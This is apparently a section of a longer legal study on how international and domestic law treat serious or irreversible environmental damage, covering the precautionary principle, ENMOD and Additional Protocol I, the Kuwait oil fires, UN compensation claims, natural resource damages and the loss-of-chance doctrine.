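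The philosopher Neil Manson, in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), divided versions of the precautionary principle into three parts, which are a kind of damage, a level of knowledge and a remedy. In Principle 15, the damage is serious or irreversible, the level of knowledge is enough to identify a threat but less than full certainty, and the remedy is any cost-effective measure. All three parts leave governments a lot of room. Governments may not use a lack of full certainty as an excuse for delay, but they may still cite other reasons, such as the expense. *Third Leg of the Tripod*, a chapter on precautionary action in international law, acknowledges this gap.

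Governments put almost the same rule into the UN climate convention of 1992, which is a binding treaty. Article 3(3) also refers to "threats of serious or irreversible damage", but it says that uncertainty "should not" justify delay, which is softer than the "shall not" in Principle 15 of the non-binding Rio Declaration. Article 3(3) adds that climate policies should be cost-effective, so that the world gets the benefits as cheaply as it can.

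Under the wording "serious or irreversible", either kind of damage is enough. A government can't use uncertainty as an excuse to ignore a threatened oil spill that would ruin a coast for ten years before it recovered, or a small loss that would be permanent. French law is narrower. The 1995 statute that brought precaution into French environmental law referred to *dommages graves et irréversibles* (serious and irreversible damage). France's constitutional Charter of the Environment of 2005 also joins the two words with "and", so neither text, read literally, covers the oil spill.

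Lawyers have disagreed about whether the precautionary principle binds states that have not agreed to it by treaty. *Third Leg of the Tripod* argues that customary law gives every state a right to act against a possible significant harm to the environment, and a duty to act if the harm might be serious or irreversible. But in a 1998 dispute over beef from hormone-treated cattle, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said that the principle's status in general international law was unclear and declined to settle the question.

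*Third Leg of the Tripod* reads the principle broadly, applying it to the high seas, Antarctica, outer space and damage that a state does inside its own borders. Even on this reading, the principle protects only the environment, so it would not cover a faction's permanent hold on power unless the faction also threatened environmental harm.

### The dams on the Danube

In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the International Court of Justice considered irreversible damage in a dispute over a dam project. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in a 1977 treaty to build dams and locks on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros and part of its work near Gabčíkovo because it feared damage to wetlands and to the groundwater that supplied Budapest. Czechoslovakia then continued with a modified scheme on its own territory and diverted most of the river in October 1992. Slovakia inherited the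 dispute when Czechoslovakia split.

Hungary's main defence was necessity, which excuses a state for breaking an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The court accepted that the natural environment could be an essential interest, and that a peril could be imminent even if the damage would take many years to appear, as long as the delay did not make the damage less certain. But it found the dangers Hungary described too uncertain, and found that Hungary had other ways to deal with them. It ruled that Hungary had no right to stop the work, that Czechoslovakia had acted unlawfully by diverting the river, and that the treaty was still in force.

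Later in the judgment, in the passage lawyers usually quote, the court said that environmental protection requires vigilance and prevention because of "the often irreversible character of damage to the environment" and the limits of what reparation can achieve. (Those limits also give courts a reason to halt some projects before a trial.) The court told the two governments to reassess the environmental effects of the Gabčíkovo plant by current standards, not those of 1977.

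Scientific uncertainty counted against Hungary, the country that wanted to be careful, because it was asking the court to excuse it from a promise. If uncertain fears were enough for that, states could leave many treaties whenever they liked. The judgment is therefore easier to reconcile with Principle 15 than it first appears. The court gave irreversibility a more modest role, as a reason to keep checking and adjusting a project while the treaty continues. Hungary never built the Nagymaros dam, but the Gabčíkovo plant still runs.

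*Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons* (Brunnée and Schrijver, 2023) cites the judgment as one of several in which the court confirmed the duty of prevention. The court later applied that duty to the climate.

### The 2001 articles on prevention

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles turn the duty of prevention into a procedure. Their threshold of "significant" harm is fairly low, but the commentary requires a real detrimental effect on matters such as health, industry, property, agriculture or the environment. What counts as significant can change as people learn more or come to value a resource more highly, so a loss of water once considered insignificant might qualify a decade later.

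Because the articles weigh probability and magnitude together, they cover both a factory that will almost certainly pollute a neighbouring country's river and a dam that is very unlikely to collapse within a century but would flood a city across the border if it did. The government responsible for the dam still has duties under the articles even if it proves that an accident is unlikely.

Under the articles, the government must require prior authorisation for such an activity and have its risks assessed. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm across the border, the government must notify the other state and wait up to six months for a reply before deciding whether to authorise the activity. The two governments then consult and look for a fair balance of interests. If they can't agree, the first government may still go ahead, but it must take the other state's interests into account.

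Irreversibility plays a smaller part in the articles than in Principle 15. A government's duty applies if the harm from an activity would be significant, whether or not it would be permanent, but the prospect of permanent damage affects how careful the government must be. When governments look for a fair balance, one factor they weigh is whether anyone could restore the environment afterwards. The commentary also says that due diligence may require measures taken out of "abundant caution" to avoid serious or irreversible damage, even without full scientific certainty.

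Brunnée and Schrijver point out that the Commission's articles cover damage only in places that another state controls, so they do not protect the high seas as such, though they do cover another state's ships there. The articles are not a treaty, and they bind states only where they restate customary law.

### Is everything irreversible?

Sunstein's objection that all losses are literally irreversible is a real problem for the blunter rules, such as paragraph 11(a) of the World Charter for Nature, which taken literally would forbid picking a flower. Manson's *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007) raises a similar difficulty with how writers on precaution and sustainable development use the word.

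Damage is usually considered reversible if the features people care about can be restored, even if some details can't. This makes a reversibility test workable, but somebody has to decide which features matter. If a company cuts down an ancient forest and replants it, the timber will be back in about 60 years, but the old trees and much of what lived in them will not return for centuries. A forester and a conservationist could agree on all those facts and still disagree about whether the damage was irreversible. The quasi-option calculation avoids part of this argument because it needs only the cost of reversal, but somebody still has to put a price on the old trees.

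This objection is also a reason to prefer the French "and", which would exclude the flower. But under "and", an official who is unsure whether damage will be permanent could do nothing, even when it would plainly be serious. A better safeguard against trivial cases is to keep "or" and read "irreversible damage" to mean only damage of some importance.

A harder objection is that precaution can also remove options. Sunstein pointed out that money spent on cutting greenhouse gas emissions cannot be recovered either, so both acting and waiting may cause irreversible losses. The economist Charles Kolstad studied this conflict in models of climate policy in 1996. Greenhouse gases last a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early, but money spent on specialised equipment is hard to recover, which is a reason to wait until more is known.

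Manson argued in his 2002 paper that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require action, the principle defeats itself, because the precaution might also cause a catastrophe. For example, a rushed attempt to give up fossil fuels might cause an economic collapse that ends in nuclear war. Pascal's wager holds that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Manson compared his argument to a well-known objection to the wager, that one can always imagine another god who punishes those believers.

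Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that the principle should apply only when the threat is realistic and other conditions are met, including that people have relatively little to gain by taking the risk. This rules out Manson's chain of events unless someone has evidence for it. The objection is also weaker against Principle 15 than against the strict version Manson attacked, because Principle 15 requires measures to be cost-effective.

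Neither reply helps when the precaution poses an equally realistic danger. After the Fukushima accident, Germany shut eight reactors and set a timetable for closing the rest. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimated that the replacement power, much of it from coal, caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year through air pollution. Those deaths were as irreversible as any from a reactor accident. The closures are also hard to undo, because owners dismantle their plants and skilled staff move on.

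The best answer to this objection is to apply the same test to the precaution. An official should ask what it would make impossible, for how long, and what it would cost to reverse. A 90-day pause under section 7(d) does well, since the project can usually resume afterwards with little lost. A permanent ban does worse, and so does a pause during which people go without something they urgently need. In the dam example, waiting for the survey is the better choice only while the delayed dam is still worth more than 5.

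## Damage to nature in war: "widespread, long-term and severe", 1976 to 2022

During the Vietnam War, American forces sprayed herbicides over large areas of forest and seeded clouds to make rain fall on enemy supply routes. Within a few years, governments had agreed two treaties that limit damage to nature in war. Both set the limit with almost the same three adjectives, but the first treaty joins them with "or" and the second with "and". The negotiators also had different durations in mind, with the first treaty meant to cover damage lasting months and the second damage lasting decades.

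### Months or decades

The first treaty began as an attempt to ban a weapon that hardly existed. In July 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the US government renounced hostile climate modification, even if it later became feasible. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical draft treaties in August 1975, and the UN General Assembly adopted a revised text in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions.

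Article I of the UN General Assembly's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1976), which lawyers usually call ENMOD, bars member states from making hostile use of "environmental modification techniques" with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" to harm another member. Article II covers any technique that changes the Earth or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes".

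The negotiators defined the adjectives in a set of agreed understandings, which appear in the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1987). "Widespread" means covering an area of several hundred square kilometres. "Long-lasting" means lasting for months, or about a season. "Severe" means seriously or significantly disrupting or harming people's lives, a country's natural or economic resources, or "other assets". Any one of the three is enough. The negotiators added that these meanings were "intended exclusively for this Convention", so they don't automatically apply to another treaty with similar words.

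Such a treaty followed six months later, in June 1977, when Additional Protocol I updated the Geneva Conventions, which protect the victims of war. Article 35(3) prohibits methods of warfare that an army intends or should expect to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the laws of war and helps governments interpret them. The ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026) describes Article 35(3) as an absolute ceiling, which an army may not exceed even out of military necessity.

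Article 55 uses the same three adjectives and mentions the health and survival of the population. Hulme, in *Taking care to protect the environment against damage*, draws attention to Article 55's neglected first sentence, which requires armies to take care to protect nature against damage of this kind. Because the duty is to take care, an army could arguably break it by being careless even if no such damage occurred.

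The protocol doesn't define "widespread", "long-term" or "severe". The legal scholar Jarose, in *A Sleeping Giant* (2024), reports that the drafting record treats "long-term" as a decade or more, though some delegates spoke of twenty or thirty years as the minimum. The record also puts the battlefield destruction in France in the First World War outside the prohibition, even though some of that damage has lasted far longer than thirty years. *Protection of the natural environment in time of armed conflict* notes that some battlefields of both world wars remain unfit for farming, or dangerous because of unexploded mines. The negotiators presumably saw such damage as a normal result of fighting and did not want to outlaw normal fighting.

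The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court, turned the protocol's words into a war crime that an individual can commit.

| | ENMOD (1976) | Additional Protocol I (1977) | Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(iv) (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Widespread, long-lasting or severe | Widespread, long-term and severe | Widespread, long-term and severe |
| Area | Several hundred square kilometres | No agreed figure | No agreed figure |
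| Duration | Months, or about a season | A decade or more, on the drafting record | Not defined |
| State of mind | Deliberate manipulation of nature for a hostile purpose | Damage intended or to be expected | Intentional attack, knowing that it will cause the damage |
| Military advantage | No excuse | No excuse | A crime only if the damage is "clearly excessive" by comparison |
| Who is responsible | The state | The state | The individual |

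The last step made a demanding test even harder to meet, because a commander who knowingly exceeds the protocol's absolute limit on damage commits no crime under this clause if the expected military advantage is large enough. The clause also applies only to wars between states. The International Criminal Court has not convicted anyone for environmental damage under it, and in 2025 the court's prosecutor published a policy on charging such damage under other parts of the statute as well.

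An attack's effects need to meet only one of ENMOD's three criteria, but all three of the protocol's. If an army burned 2,000 square kilometres of a neighbour's forest and the forest recovered in eight years, the effects would be widespread and long-lasting by ENMOD's definitions, but eight years is probably too short for the protocol. If an army permanently poisoned the only spring in a small valley, the effects would again count as long-lasting under ENMOD. The protocol wouldn't cover them, even though they are irreversible, because a single valley is not widespread.

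### The oil fires in Kuwait

In early 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 700 oil wells as they withdrew from Kuwait. The American Society of International Law's *UN Commission Awards Compensation for Environmental and Public Health Damage* describes fires that burned for months, lakes of oil on the desert and spills into the Persian Gulf many times larger than the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska.

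Iraq had not joined either treaty, so lawyers could only argue about how the treaties would have applied if it had. Months of burning easily met ENMOD's definition of "long-lasting", so the dispute over that treaty was about Iraq's method. Argentina called the destruction "a clear-cut example" of what ENMOD prohibits, and at least three other governments took a similar view. The legal writer Laura Edgerton replied that Iraq had not been trying to change the climate, and so had not deliberately manipulated a natural process.

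Under Additional Protocol I, by contrast, setting fire to oil wells was plainly a method of warfare, but it was unclear whether the damage was "long-term". The US Defense Department told Congress in 1992 that negotiators had measured "long-term" in decades, and that damage that was severe in the ordinary sense might not qualify.

Crews had put out the last fire by November 1991, which seemed to support the doubters. But thirty years later Kuwait was still cleaning up oil-soaked soil, so part of the damage may well have been long-term, though nobody could have proved that in 1992. The protocol partly avoids this difficulty because it also covers damage that an army should expect, but a court would then have to decide what retreating officers should have known about the state of a desert twenty years later.

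### The review of the NATO bombing

The next test came when NATO governments, some of which had joined the protocol, bombed Yugoslavia from 24 March to 9 June 1999. Their targets included a petrochemical complex and a fertiliser company at Pančevo. Critics asked the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) to investigate NATO's leaders. A committee advised her, and its conclusions appear in the ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000).

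The committee worked only from documents and relied heavily on a UN environmental study. The study found no catastrophe for the Balkans as a whole but serious pollution at four places, some of it older than the war. The committee called the protocol's wording a "triple, cumulative standard" and took "long-term" to mean years rather than months. It concluded that the damage did not meet that standard and advised the prosecutor not to open an investigation. It acknowledged that a year after the bombing might be too early to judge the long-term effects.

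This was probably the right answer on the evidence the committee had. More generally, the committee thought it would be "extremely difficult" to build even a preliminary case on Articles 35 and 55. It preferred to apply the ordinary rule of proportionality, under which environmental harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. But it found that this rule gives no concrete guidance on how much harm is excessive.

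A commander's honest mistake can also be a defence. The committee cited the case of the German general Lothar Rendulic, who devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark during a retreat in the Second World War. A tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of wanton devastation because he believed military necessity required the destruction, even if he was wrong.

The ordinary rules have another gap. They protect civilian objects, and the ICRC's *Guidelines on the Protection of the Natural Environment in Armed Conflict* (2020) treat every part of nature as a civilian object unless it becomes a military target. But some lawyers and governments accept this only for the parts that people use or depend on. On their view, an army need not consider harm to a desert bush, or presumably to a rare species that people neither use nor depend on.

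### Compensation without a threshold

Iraq had to pay for the damage in the Gulf under a rule that did not require the damage to be widespread, long-term or severe. In April 1991 the UN Security Council declared Iraq liable for "any direct loss, damage, including environmental damage and the depletion of natural resources" that resulted from its invasion of Kuwait. Because the invasion itself was unlawful, claimants did not have to show that the environmental damage was bad enough to be unlawful too.

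The Council set up the United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) to assess the claims. *What can we learn from the UN post-war compensation system* (2016), from the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), describes it as the first body of its kind after an international war. The UNCC's *Category F* explains that the environmental claims covered damage in the Gulf region and the costs of governments outside the region that had sent help.

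Iraq argued that "pure" environmental damage, such as harm to wildlife that nobody sells, did not qualify for compensation. The panel of commissioners disagreed and held that a direct loss counted whether or not it had commercial value, and whether it was temporary or permanent. Some treaties on oil pollution exclude pure environmental damage, but the panel did not think this limited what a state owes after breaking international law. Where a loss had no market price, the panel sometimes valued it at the cost of a project that would make up for it. It paid for shoreline preserves in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia on this basis, and for a programme to restore rangeland in Jordan that refugees' livestock and camps had damaged.

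According to the UNCC, governments submitted 168 environmental claims worth $84.9 billion. The Commission made awards on 109 of these, totalling $5.26 billion, or 6.2 percent of the amount claimed, compared with about 15 percent across all kinds of claim. Kuwait's national oil company received $14.7 billion for lost production and sales, according to AP's *UN Panel Pays $600M to Kuwait Oil Firm for Invasion by Iraq*. That is nearly three times the total for environmental damage.

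The main difficulty was proving what the invasion had caused. In the last group of claims, which covered the environment and public health, governments asked for about $50 billion and received $252 million. The panel accepted that smoke from the fires had reached Iran, but Iran could not show that the smoke had damaged its historic monuments. It also could not separate the war's effect on its marine life from that of the oil industry's usual pollution. The Commission did help claimants look for evidence. UN News' *UN panel awards $842 million in claims arising from Iraq's invasion* reports awards of $243 million to five countries for 69 monitoring and assessment claims.

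A rule without a threshold doesn't make compensation easy to win, but it lets a government recover part of its loss. A government that could prove only a tenth of its loss might recover that tenth, while under the protocol's standard, one that proved damage lasting nine years instead of the required decade would have no case. The scheme worked partly because of this wording, but also because Iraq had lost the war and the Security Council took a share of its oil revenue until the last award was paid in 2022. The Council could not have done that to a permanent member, which could have vetoed the decision.

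### Does ENMOD reach further than lawyers thought?

Lawyers have regarded ENMOD for most of its history as a ban on techniques that exist only in science fiction, and one scholar called it a "toothless tiger". Its understandings give earthquakes, tsunamis, cyclones and changes in ocean currents as examples of what a prohibited technique might cause, and armies can't produce most of these at will.

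Jarose argues that this reading gets the list wrong. In her view, the negotiators meant it to give examples of results so serious that causing them on purpose would always break the treaty, not to define a technique. Any other result would break the treaty only if it fit one of the three adjectives. Sweden's delegate complained at the time that the examples made the threshold look higher than it was, and the American delegate gave essentially the explanation that Jarose adopts. The Dutch delegate tried to think of hostile acts the treaty would still allow, and came up with clearing fog and diverting a creek near a border.

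Evidence from before and after the treaty's adoption also supports her reading. A Canadian working paper of 1975 listed simple methods such as burning vegetation, starting landslides and diverting rivers. Spraying herbicides takes little more technology than dusting crops, and member states agreed at a 1992 review conference, held partly because of the Kuwait fires, that ENMOD prohibits the hostile use of herbicides if it upsets a region's ecological balance.

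Jarose concludes that the treaty covers any method, however simple, if a member state deliberately uses it to change the environment for a military or other hostile purpose and this actually harms another member. The treaty does not cover accidental damage from ordinary weapons, however bad it is.

Some evidence counts against her view. The preamble refers to "new means of warfare", and the governments at the 1992 conference could not agree on whether the treaty covered simple methods other than herbicides. The ICRC's 2026 description still focuses on hurricanes, tidal waves and changes in climate, though it also mentions upsetting a region's ecological balance. But under the opposing view, the treaty would cover herbicides and weapons that nobody has invented, and nothing in between. Canada's delegate raised this objection in 1992, and it is hard to answer.

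Her best example is the Kakhovka dam in southern Ukraine, which collapsed in June 2023. Russia and Ukraine both belong to ENMOD. The disaster affected about 7,300 square kilometres, more than ten times what the understandings require, and the water carried oil and toxic metals into the Black Sea. If Russia destroyed the dam on purpose, which it denies, it very likely broke the treaty.

Her argument is weaker for China's artificial islands in the South China Sea. China built military bases on living reefs, and the loss of fish may have hurt Vietnam, another member. But Article I covers environmental change used "as the means" of harming another state. China apparently built on the reefs to get runways, and the harm to Vietnam's fisheries looks like a side effect.

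Even on Jarose's reading, the treaty depends on the Security Council, where Russia and China could each veto action against themselves. No state had lodged a formal complaint by 2024. Governments have shown little interest in the treaty since 1992. When the UN asked in 2013 whether they wanted another review conference, fewer than ten said yes.

ENMOD's definition of "severe" is unusually broad. It includes disruption to human life and to "other assets", and it doesn't require a death or a minimum financial loss. That definition alone might describe what happens to a society when a faction holds power permanently. But the treaty applies only when a state manipulates a natural process to harm another state, and a faction that uses AI to control its own population is neither manipulating a natural process nor harming another state.

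### The 2022 principles and the case for a high threshold

In 2022 the International Law Commission completed 27 principles on protecting the environment in relation to armed conflicts. It did not change either threshold. It repeated the protocol's three adjectives, still joined by "and", and copied ENMOD's prohibition almost unchanged.

The principles also widened the law by covering the periods before and after a war as well as the fighting, and by including civil wars and military occupation. They protect the "environment" instead of the "natural environment". CEOBS recorded, while the Commission was still deciding, that governments were divided over this wording. Under the principles, a state whose unlawful act in connection with a war damages the environment must make full reparation, including for damage to the environment in itself. As in the Gulf claims, this duty applies even if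 the damage is not "widespread, long-term and severe".

The principles are not a treaty. The Commission said that some of them restate existing law and others are recommendations. Canada, France, Israel and the United States were among the governments that objected to parts of the draft, including its account of what customary law requires.

Governments set the protocol's threshold so high because Article 35(3) allows no exception for military necessity. With a low threshold, the rule could force an army to put more civilians in danger. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt gave the example of a commander who must avoid a fragile, empty region and therefore advances through a populated one, where more civilians will die. The rule may also have helped deter armies from the worst damage, in which case the lack of cases would be a sign of success. Nobody has good evidence either way, but the NATO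 review suggests that the threshold is so high that prosecutors would struggle to use it even if an army crossed it.

The Kuwait fires were in doubt under the protocol partly because it joins its conditions with "and", but also because it requires damage to last for decades. The fires would have met ENMOD's definitions even if those were joined by "and", because they affected a large area for months and did serious harm. When a rule requires every condition to be met, the strictest one decides the result, so one extreme figure can make the others irrelevant. Joining the protocol's adjectives with "or" would let the loosest condition decide, and the protocol would then cover a single bomb crater that never filled in, because that damage is long-term.

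Drafters can avoid both results by keeping "and" and choosing moderate figures, or by using "or" and adding a minimum level of seriousness. Anyone drafting the proposed crime of ecocide, which reuses these words, faces the same choice. According to the UN disarmament office's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, several governments tried to remove or clarify the three adjectives during the original ENMOD talks and again at the review conferences, but they never reached agreement.

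## Liability for damaged nature and lost options, 1989 to 2018

A wild seabird has no owner who could sue for its death and no market price on which a court could base damages, so ordinary liability law gave polluters little reason to avoid harming it. The panel on the Gulf War claims dealt with this problem for a single war. From 1989, courts and lawmakers developed more general ways to decide who can claim for damaged nature and how much the loss is worth.

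### Values that no market records

The American Superfund law of 1980, which covers toxic spills, already made polluters liable for "injury to, destruction of, or loss of natural resources". It dealt with the lack of an owner by having federal and state governments claim the money as trustees for the public. They may spend it only on restoring or replacing the resources, or on acquiring an equivalent.

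In 1986 the Interior Department issued rules for calculating damages for harm to natural resources. A polluter would owe the cost of restoration or the value of the lost uses, whichever was lower, and officials had to base that value on market prices where they existed. Ten states and three environmental groups challenged the rules, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on them in 1989 in *State of Ohio v. United States Department of the Interior*. The opinion gives the example of a spill that kills a colony of fur seals. Under the rules, each seal would be worth about $15, the price of its pelt, even if restoring the colony cost far more.

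The court struck down both the "lesser of" rule and the priority for market prices. It found that Congress had meant polluters to pay for restoration, and it thought prices were a poor guide to value. Entrance fees at national parks, for example, are low because Congress wants people to visit, not because the parks are worth little.

The court also held that governments could recover two kinds of value that the department had allowed only when officials could find no use value at all:

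- **Option value** is what people would pay to keep the possibility of using something later, although they don't use it now. Someone with no plans to visit the Grand Canyon might pay to protect it in case they change their mind. (Quasi-option value, by contrast, comes from the chance of learning more before deciding.)
- **Existence value** is what people would pay just to know that something still exists, even if they never expect to use it.

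The US Forest Service notes that studies have found existence value in historic places and great works of art as well as in nature. People might also value the existence of free elections, but the Superfund law covers only natural resources.

Existence value has no market price, so officials estimate it by asking people in surveys what they would pay, a method called contingent valuation. Industry groups told the court that this was speculation. They cited a whooping crane study in which Texans' answers averaged $7.13 each, which came to roughly $100 million for the state and would have come to $1.58 billion for the whole country. The judges did not object to the larger figure, because if people outside Texas cared about the bird, they had lost something too. They upheld the use of surveys, though a polluter could still present evidence against the result.

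The wording of a survey can affect its results more than the judges acknowledged. In a study they mentioned, goose hunters wanted a total of $1,411,000 to give up their permits but would have paid only $293,000 for them. The Interior Department chose to ask what people would pay, which gives lower figures. For a permanent loss, asking what people would accept as compensation arguably fits better, since the public is giving up something it already had. A later survey by William Desvousges and colleagues suggested a worse problem, that people were expressing general concern for birds instead of valuing a particular loss. On average, they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A government panel that included Kenneth Arrow nevertheless concluded in 1993 that carefully designed surveys could give courts a reasonable starting point.

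*Natural Resource Damages From Oil Spills* (Dunford, 1992) explains that Congress took a similar approach to restoration costs in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The Exxon Valdez had spilled oil off Alaska the year before, and Exxon settled the governments' civil claims in 1991 for about $900 million. A survey for the state of Alaska later estimated the lost existence and similar values at about $2.8 billion.

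The D.C. Circuit also let the Interior Department discount future losses by 10 percent a year. The judges reasoned that a polluter who pays now for restoration in five years can pay less, because the money will earn interest. That makes sense for a repair bill, but discounting almost erases the difference between a long loss and a permanent one. At 10 percent, losing $100,000 a year for 50 years is worth about $991,000 today, and losing it forever is worth $1 million, so the polluter would pay less than 1 percent more for making the damage permanent. Even at 4 percent, it would pay only about 16 percent more.

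### Repair in three parts

The European Union's *Directive 2004/35/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), usually called the Environmental Liability Directive, mainly requires businesses to repair the environmental damage they cause rather than pay compensation for it. Companies in listed industries, such as waste treatment and chemical manufacturing, are strictly liable for damage to protected species and habitats, water and land. Other businesses are liable only for damage to protected species and habitats, and only if they were at fault. Public authorities enforce the directive. It gives private citizens no right to compensation and leaves personal injury, damage to private property and economic loss to other laws.

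Officials first estimate the baseline, the condition nature would have been in without the damage. If a marsh was already half dry when a company polluted it, the company has to restore it only to that half-dry condition.

Officials then decide whether the damage to a species or habitat is significant, using measurable facts such as the number of animals, the area affected, and how rare the species or habitat is and how well it can regenerate. Damage with a proven effect on human health always counts as significant. Officials may disregard changes smaller than normal natural fluctuations, and damage from which the species or habitat will recover to its baseline, or something equivalent, "within a short time and without intervention". The directive does not define "a short time". Officials could probably disregard damage to a river if its fish population recovered by the following spring,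 but probably not if recovery took fifteen years.

If a company does significant damage, such as ruining 10 hectares of protected marsh with a chemical spill, it may owe up to three kinds of remediation.

| Remediation | The loss it covers | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | The damage to the marsh itself | Removes the polluted mud and replants, which brings back 80 percent of the marsh's functions over 10 years |
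| Complementary | The 20 percent that never comes back | Creates 2 hectares of similar marsh nearby, which also takes 10 years to mature |
| Compensatory | The loss during those 10 years | Improves another marsh enough to add the equivalent of 2.5 working hectares for 20 years |

The directive calls the losses before recovery "interim losses". In this example, 10 hectares of working marsh are missing just after the spill and none after 10 years. If recovery is steady, an average of 5 hectares is missing over those 10 years, a loss of 50 hectare-years. The extra 2.5 hectares make up that loss over 20 years. A real calculation would normally require somewhat more than 2.5 hectares, because the replacement benefits arrive later than the losses.

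Officials must also consider leaving the original marsh to recover naturally. If the marsh took 30 years to reach the same 80 percent, the company would avoid paying for digging and replanting, but the interim loss would rise to 130 hectare-years. The company therefore has a reason to repair the marsh quickly whenever that costs less than the extra compensation.

Under the nuclear liability treaties, an operator can pay less for permanent damage than for damage it can repair. The directive's complementary remediation also avoids this problem by requiring the company to make up for the permanent damage as well. Officials look first for replacements of the same type, quality and quantity. If there are none, they can accept something different, such as a larger area of poorer habitat, or use monetary valuation to decide how much remediation the company must do.

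But officials can stop restoration before nature returns to its baseline if no significant risk remains and the further cost would be disproportionate to the benefit. This exception is likely to matter most for rare habitats, which are often the hardest to replace.

### Damage that can reproduce

A genetically modified plant can multiply, unlike a spilled chemical, which eventually thins out. In October 2010, governments adopted the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, which covers damage from modified organisms that have moved from one country to another. It is the first treaty to define damage to biodiversity, according to a factsheet from its parent agreement, the Convention on Biological Diversity. The protocol took effect in March 2018, and the convention's *Parties to Nagoya* lists 55 members.

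The damage must be measurable or otherwise observable, and significant. The treaty text on the Slovak legal portal Slov-Lex (2018) lists "long-term or permanent change" as one factor in deciding whether damage is significant. This means change that will not be reversed by natural recovery "within a reasonable period of time". Other factors include the extent of the change, harm to human health and any reduction in the goods and services that nature provides. Lawyers who drafted a definition of the crime of ecocide in 2021 reused the words about natural recovery.

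The treaty does not say what period is reasonable, so a government could allow a pond three years and a forest eighty. The test also counts only natural recovery. If a modified weed took over a pond and would never die out naturally, the change would count as permanent even if two workers could pull up every plant in an afternoon. The test is therefore broader than an ordinary reversibility test. It gives officials a reason to require the clean-up, and the ease of the work affects only the cost.

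The protocol is also a fairly close legal parallel to the spread model, because both cases involve something that people can copy, or that copies itself, after it leaves its owner's control. But the protocol requires an actual harmful effect on biodiversity, or a sufficient likelihood of one if nobody acts in time, and it is not enough that nobody can recall the organism.

### Three hundred trees

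In 2018, the International Court of Justice decided its first claim for environmental compensation. The case concerned channels that Nicaragua had dug in 2010 and 2013 through a protected wetland on Costa Rica's side of the border. Its workers had felled nearly 300 trees and cleared 6.19 hectares of vegetation.

In *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018), the International Court of Justice held that a state must pay for damage to the environment "in and of itself", as well as for the victim's expenses. The payment can cover restoration and the loss of nature's goods and services before recovery. The two governments agreed on the principle but disagreed widely on the amount.

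| | Costa Rica claimed | Nicaragua accepted | Court awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost environmental goods and services | $2,823,112 | Up to $34,987 | $120,000 |
| Restoration | $57,634 | Nothing | $2,708 |
| Monitoring, a dyke and other expenses | $3,830,939 | $153,517 | $236,032 |
| Total before interest | $6,711,685 | $188,504 | $358,741 |

With interest, the award came to $378,890.59, which Nicaragua paid in full on 8 March 2018, according to the human rights network ESCR-Net.

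Costa Rica had priced six kinds of goods and services, mostly using studies of other ecosystems, and had assumed that all six would take 50 years to recover. The court found no clear evidence of the wetland's condition before the damage and noted that some parts of an ecosystem take longer to recover than others. It rejected two of the six claims for lack of proof, including one that the land now gave the area less protection from floods and other natural hazards.

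Nicaragua had offered $309 per hectare per year, the rate at which Costa Rica pays landowners to conserve forest. The court rejected this too, because the payment reflects what a landowner gives up by not farming, which may be much less than the forest is worth.

The judges started instead from Nicaragua's alternative estimate of $84,296, found it too low and raised it to $120,000. They did not explain the size of the increase. Following the *Trail Smelter* tribunal, they held that they could award an approximate sum because uncertainty about the size of a loss should not let a wrongdoer pay nothing.

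Two judges objected to the sum awarded, for opposite reasons. In the *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard* (2018), John Dugard called it "grossly inadequate" for deliberate damage to a protected wetland and noted that many of the trees were more than 100 years old. In the *Separate opinion of Judge Donoghue* (2018), Joan Donoghue thought the sum was higher than the evidence supported. She pointed out that about 52 hectares of nearby forest had been cleared for farming, almost twenty times the area of forest at issue.

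Donoghue is more persuasive on the evidence, because Costa Rica said little about what had lived on the land. But the award shows how strongly requiring proof favours losses that can be documented with an invoice. The court awarded Costa Rica $131,067.50 for the helicopter hours it used to build a small dyke, more than it awarded for the lost trees, plants, wildlife habitat and carbon storage combined.

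### Loss of chance

Some courts also compensate people for a lost chance, even if nobody can show that it would have led to a gain. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an English actress had reached the last 50 in a contest for 12 theatre engagements, but the organiser didn't give her proper notice of the final interview. The Court of Appeal upheld a jury's award of £100 for the lost chance, although she might well have lost the contest anyway.

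The loss-of-chance doctrine matters most in medicine. Suppose 100 patients have the same cancer. Prompt treatment would cure 40 of them, but doctors carelessly miss the disease, and late treatment cures only 15. The delay has killed 25 people, but nobody can tell which of the 85 who died would have lived. Each family can show only a 29 percent probability (25 out of 85) that the delay caused the death. Ordinary negligence law requires more than 50 percent, so every family loses and the doctors pay nothing.

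Under the loss-of-chance doctrine, the damage is the fall in the patient's chance of survival from 40 to 15 percent. If a court would award $1 million for a death, each of the 85 bereaved families receives a quarter of that, or $250,000. The total is $21.25 million, less than the $25 million that 25 deaths would cost, because the 15 survivors receive nothing.

The ordinary rule can also make doctors pay too much. If prompt treatment would have cured 60 of the 100 patients and late treatment cured none, every family could prove its case, and the doctors would pay for 100 deaths even though they caused only 60.

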